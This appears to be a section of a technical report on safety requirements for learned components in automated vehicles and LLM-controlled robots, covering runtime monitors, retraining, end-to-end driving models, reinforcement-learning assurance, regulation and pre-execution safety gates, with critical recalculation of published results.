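**Fallback.** A fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the car has to begin a manoeuvre towards that state, or hand over to a person, when it reaches the border of the ODD. But stopping in a traffic lane in fog may be the most dangerous choice. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes more generally that a stop can work as designed and still leave the vehicle in an unacceptable position. It suggests narrowing the ODD to places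 where the vehicle can stop acceptably, or letting the vehicle continue to a better spot. Slowing down early also helps, and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers reduced operation before the vehicle reaches the limit.

The finished requirement might read: "The monitor shall raise an alarm within 3 seconds of the detection range falling below 60 m. It shall miss at most one fog bank in 100 and raise at most one false alarm in 100 hours. After an alarm, the car shall slow at 2 m/s² until it can stop within its current detection range, and shall leave the road at the next safe place." No sensor measures detection range directly, so engineers would still have to convert the 60 m to a visibility in metres.

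### How well do monitors work?

Current monitors are a long way from such figures. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the permitted approach.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images.
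- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for values inside the network that differ from those seen during correct detections.

The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Together, the three monitors roughly halved the undetected errors, to 10.5% of images, but they also rejected 31.1% of the test set that the network had handled correctly. The table shows the effect on the images that remain. Its figures, except for the errors caught, are recalculated from the published results.

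| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught (share of all images) | Errors caught by rejecting as many images at random | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 17.7% |

On these images, the ODD and OOD monitors do little better than chance. This counts less against the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the agreed limits whether or not the network would have worked beyond them. It also checked only part of the ODD, because the dataset does not record weather.

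The OOD monitor did much better on artificially damaged images. In the heaviest fog, it caught 96% of the errors, but it also rejected about 95% of all images, even though the network was still right in 71% of them. Under medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

A monitor can also learn to predict the errors that matter. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to recognise images in which a detector has missed at least one person. It compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement as a warning. The area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, was 92.9% for this monitor and 52% to 54% for three out-of-distribution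 (OOD) methods. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images.

Part of this gain may come from recognising crowds. The test images contain four people on average, and a detector with a 64.3% chance of finding each person would find all four only 17% of the time if misses were independent. Crowded images therefore nearly always count as failures. A car that distrusts its detector whenever it sees a crowd is appropriately cautious, but it may make little progress in a city centre.

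The benefit mostly disappears on unfamiliar images. Across six collections that include sketches, cartoons and bad weather, average recall rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. For bad weather alone, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% on new domains as well in their conclusion, but their own results contradict this. At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 false alarms an hour, far more than the one per 100 hours derived for the fog monitor. Software could require several warnings in a row before reacting, but that takes time, and false alarms may also occur several times in a row. The researchers did not measure how long the monitor takes to run.

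### What to re-examine after retraining

If the team responds to the fog failures by adding foggy images and retraining the detector, repeating only the fog tests is not enough, because the network may now do worse in other conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues report retraining results only for scenarios that had failed before, so their results would not show whether performance dropped in the others.

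The monitors need attention too, even if nobody has changed their code:

| Item | Why retraining affects it |
|---|---|
| OMS monitor | It learned its normal values from the old network |
| OOD monitor | If developers refit it to the new training data, fog becomes normal and no longer triggers an alarm, even if the network still fails in fog |
| ODD | The new network may cope with more conditions, or with fewer |
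| Safety case | Its test results belong to the old version |

A monitor can stay unchanged only if it measures something outside the network, such as visibility or altitude, and even then its limits may need revising. Hodge and colleagues likewise say that a lasting shift in the data can require updates to the model, the out-of-distribution detector, the operational design domain and the safety case, starting again from the system specification.

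Standards increasingly call for this kind of upkeep. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) note in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that ISO/PAS 8800 treats the safety argument as work that continues throughout the system's life, and that international rules require such an argument for the approval of automated vehicles. They propose a process in which companies monitor and update the argument after release, and illustrate it with a vehicle's response to leaving its operational design domain (ODD). As of October 2026, rules specifying which tests a company must repeat after retraining were harder to find.

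In the school bus case, the American regulator, NHTSA, acted on how the software behaved after release. On 24 November 2025, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had implemented an appropriate fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The recall covers versions from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. If the car cited on 1 December was running a later version, the update had not removed every cause. These reports do not establish that Waymo had retrained a model, and a recall defined by version numbers works the same way whether or not it had.

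### Failures that nobody sees

The Austin violations were discovered because school buses carry cameras, and even then the district reviewed its footage only after the incident in Georgia. Most failures leave no such record. If a fleet passes dangerously close to wheelchair users 50 times a year, and each pass has a 2% chance of being reported, the probability that the company hears of none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Simulation helps only with conditions that somebody has put into the scenario grammar, as Bennaceur and colleagues concede.

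Monitors can record events that no person notices, but a learned monitor can miss events too. Like the detector, it needs training data, a test set and limits on its errors, and it may need another monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a learned perception monitor on the assumption that a separate monitor already detects when the car leaves its ODD. Engineers can end this chain with a check simple enough to verify by conventional means. Dario and colleagues suggest that rule-based ODD monitors, which compare measured values with fixed limits, could serve this purpose. Such a rule can establish that an aircraft is too high or that visibility is below 100 m, but it cannot recognise an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian.

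## What changes when the learned component chooses the actions?

The requirements so far apply to a network that recognises something, such as a pedestrian or a lane marking, and passes the result to ordinary code that decides what to do. In an end-to-end driving system, one trained model takes in camera images and outputs steering and braking. The model doesn't have to output pedestrian detections, so engineers have no separate detector to hold to a limit of 7% missed pedestrians. They can count how often the car fails to brake, but that doesn't measure how often the model misses a pedestrian, because it may detect someone and still not brake.

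Crashes also become harder to investigate. The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash to particular faults because Uber's system had separate parts. If Uber had used a single model, the records might have shown only that the car braked too late. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the difficulty of finding the source of an error as a drawback of end-to-end systems, and their smaller number of components as an advantage.

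### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. York wrote AMLAS for models trained on labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to RL under the name AMLAS-RL.

In the first stage of AMLAS, engineers still allocate safety requirements to the component. In the second, they would translate these into figures for the model, such as an acceptable rate of misses. That is difficult for an RL model because nobody knows in advance which action is right in each situation. A single action is also rarely safe or unsafe by itself, since steering towards an obstacle does no harm if the next action is to steer away. The requirements therefore have to describe sequences of actions, and a sequence of actions is the behaviour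 of the vehicle. How far the component's requirements overlap with the system's depends on how much the model controls, and a model that only steers can still have requirements of its own.

Engineers also mark the requirements that conflict with the goal, because developers will have to weigh those requirements against the goal in the reward. In the third stage, a training plan and two test plans replace the datasets. An independent team writes the second test plan, which the developers do not see.

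The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination before its energy runs out after 250 time steps. On the way, it should avoid an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. It has three requirements, slightly reworded here:

- SR1: The vehicle reaches its destination with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- SR2: It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
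- SR3: It collides with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The model controls the whole vehicle, so Imrie and colleagues pass all three to the developers without translating them.

| Test | Reached destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
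| Mathematical model built from 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in general but breaks SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise going back to the third stage. For SR1, the evidence is weaker than these conclusions suggest. An observed rate of 60.8% over 500 missions is consistent with a true rate as low as 57% at 95% confidence, and even 60.4% over 5,000 missions would be consistent with 59.3%. The 250 missions also do not prove that the vehicle falls short of SR1 near the obstacle.

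SR2 limits the number of steps each mission can spend in unsafe zones, but the test results are only averages across missions. If nine missions in ten spent 6 steps in these zones and the tenth spent 100, the average would be 15.4, which is within the limit, but one mission in ten would reach five times that limit.

The translation missing from the second stage happens later, in the reward. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to its destination, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. A hundred steps in an unsafe zone therefore carry the same penalty as a collision, a ratio that the paper does not derive from its hazard analysis. The penalty per step does not change at step 20, the limit in SR2, and there is no penalty for running out of energy. Of the verifiers' 500 missions, 34% ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, which means that the vehicle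 ran out of energy. Successful missions in the developers' test took 89 steps on average, so the vehicle probably got stuck in many of the missions that ran out of energy.

A requirement that developers can use as written may still need translating for testers. Writing the requirements as formulas for the verification software introduced another error. The paper swaps the labels for "collided" and "arrived", so the printed formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions and an arrival in at most 10%. The published results fit the intended version.

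### What regulators require of the whole car

A regulator can set requirements on behaviour without asking how the software works. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations did so on 24 June 2026, when it adopted rules for driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The central requirement in the January draft was that the system be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

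The draft relies on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, and their test environments, including simulators, have to meet credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. Under draft guidance from July, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the competent and careful driver is a general concept and manufacturers should explain how they apply it, so they still have to derive the number themselves.

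UN Regulation 185, one of the two legal texts, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

These rules cover end-to-end systems but have no special provisions for them. On 2 October 2026, Japan proposed a way to develop such provisions, citing limited insight into how these models make decisions and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding causes after an accident. The proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, sets out steps for discussion but no requirements yet. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. Two days before Japan's proposal, Britain had pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement, so the regulation itself evidently has gaps in traceability.

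On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, an end-to-end driver assistance system that a human driver must supervise. The approval combines UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, with Article 39 of the EU's approval rules. Article 39 lets a member state approve technology for which no harmonised rules exist, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. An end-to-end system may need this route because developers cannot always keep a learned system within fixed limits or make it repeat a test run exactly.

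Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements, over 4,500 track scenarios and 1.6 million km of driving on EU roads, according to Electrek (2026). RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it also carried out more than 1,000 test runs itself and checked how Tesla had collected its data. The authority now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, EVwire reports.

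Even this much testing provides little evidence about rare accidents. If no serious crash had occurred in 1.6 million km, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 530,000 km. Fatal crashes in western Europe are hundreds of times rarer than that. The figure would also describe the car and its driver together. RDW, as quoted by EVwire, bases its comparison with other assistance systems on the "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver", so its argument would not apply to a driverless car.

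### Looking inside the model

Developers can train a model end to end and still keep some of the old structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a model, which also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these outputs for safety checks while the car drives.

Engineers could again set a miss rate for the list of objects. If a car drove past a stopped school bus, they could look up whether the bus was on the list. But the parts of Waymo's model also exchange embeddings, strings of numbers with no fixed human meaning. If the driving part relies on those, it may ignore a pedestrian who is on the list or brake for one who is not. Engineers could then learn from a recall of 99% for the list how good the safety check can be, but much less about how the car drives.

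*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly proposes combining modules with end-to-end learning so that engineers can interpret and debug the result. According to the paper, today's methods of approving a car module by module will probably reach their limits with full autonomy, but they can serve as a basis for extensions.

### A separate safety layer

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and add a simpler safety layer that overrides it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this in simulation with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. TransFuser++ was not designed to work with other modules, but the safety layer could still receive its obstacle detections, lane estimates and control commands.

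ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a strict requirement between redundant subsystems if the subsystems are independent, as *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains. This can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a car is allowed to hit at most one pedestrian per 100 million km and somebody steps in front of it every 1,000 km (invented figures). The car is then allowed to fail in at most one of 100,000 encounters, and testers need about 300,000 encounters without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. If an independent safety layer fails once in 100 encounters, the driving model is allowed to fail once in 1,000, so testers need only about 3,000 encounters without a failure for the model and 300 for the layer.

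The saving depends on the layer failing independently of the driving model, and a shared cause of failure such as fog would destroy that independence. A layer that gets all its obstacle detections from the model would not be independent. Testers could avoid assuming independence by testing the layer only in encounters where the model has failed. But they would need about 300 such failures, and at one failure per 1,000 encounters, that again means about 300,000 encounters.

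### Task safety contracts for robots

Some robots use a language model to turn spoken or written commands into a plan or program. ARGOS, described earlier, generates safety requirements for such commands. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeGate, a layer that decides whether the robot may carry out a command and, if so, enforces conditions during execution.

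First, a language model identifies hazards arising from the command, the surroundings and the user, and lists any missing information. The system then matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote using the robot standard ISO 13482. It decides what to do with the command by fixed rules. It rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and prompts the user if important information or a template is missing. Otherwise it authorises the command and compiles a contract from the templates.

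A contract contains three kinds of condition. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", they might be:

| Kind | When it applies | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | At every state | The cup stays upright |
| Guard | Before a particular action | The coffee is below 50°C before the robot hands it over |
| Abort condition | Stops the robot if it becomes true | Someone is within 30 cm while the robot is driving |

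A program checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor checks the conditions again before and after each action. After a violation, the robot halts and takes no further actions.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on commands they compiled themselves. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier safety systems that cannot ask questions. The counts below follow from the published percentages, which fit 229 commands, not the stated 230.

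| Method | Safe commands authorised (of 83) | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Ambiguous commands it asked about (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | – |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | – |

SafeGate combines caution and usefulness better than the others. It had no failures in 100 unsafe commands, but its true failure rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. It should have asked for clarification on all 46 ambiguous commands, but it decided 33 of them without asking. Both language models in the comparison are old by the standards of 2026, so a newer one with a plain prompt might do better.

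In a second test, which used 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard authorised 28. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refuses every command would have matched SafeGate's score.

Neither test measures the contracts, because the first covers only the decision and no task in the second reached execution. Obi and colleagues ran contracts on a real robot and found them useful, but they give no figures.

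A contract's author would also have to close gaps in the design. If one action is to drive 5 m at 0.5 m/s, the monitor as described checks before the robot sets off and again ten seconds later, and a child can run into its path between the checks. Halting may also be unsafe if the robot is holding hot coffee above somebody. And the robot can apply the 30 cm condition only if it detects the person, so safety again depends on a detector that sometimes misses people. Engineers can derive a limit on its miss rate from the contract.

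### What a missing detector costs

One view is that a system without separate parts has no basis for traceable requirements. Pai could derive a network's allowed miss rate from a limit on missed signs, though only for independent errors. An end-to-end model has no such step between the hazard and the network. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the safety argument for an end-to-end car by phase of development: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release. This keeps each claim linked to its evidence, but it does not identify which part of the model to repair or set a limit on how often any part may fail.

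The opposing view is that component metrics were only a substitute for measuring how safely the car behaves. A detector can meet its target for mean average precision and still miss too many stop signs, and better detection can make a car brake unnecessarily. A requirement such as "the car stops for pedestrians" addresses the danger directly, and SMIRK's developers worded their hazards this way before they had a network.

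The second view is more convincing about what to require, but the first is more convincing about how to show that a car complies. For the delivery vehicle, 500 missions were enough to check a 10% limit on collisions, but no such test could check a limit of one collision in a billion hours. That is a strong reason to put a separately tested safety layer around an end-to-end model, even if it causes some needless braking.

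However, behavioural requirements can also be incomplete. The requirement missing in Tempe was about behaviour, and a list of test scenarios in which people cross only at crosswalks would also have left out people crossing elsewhere, whatever software was driving the car.
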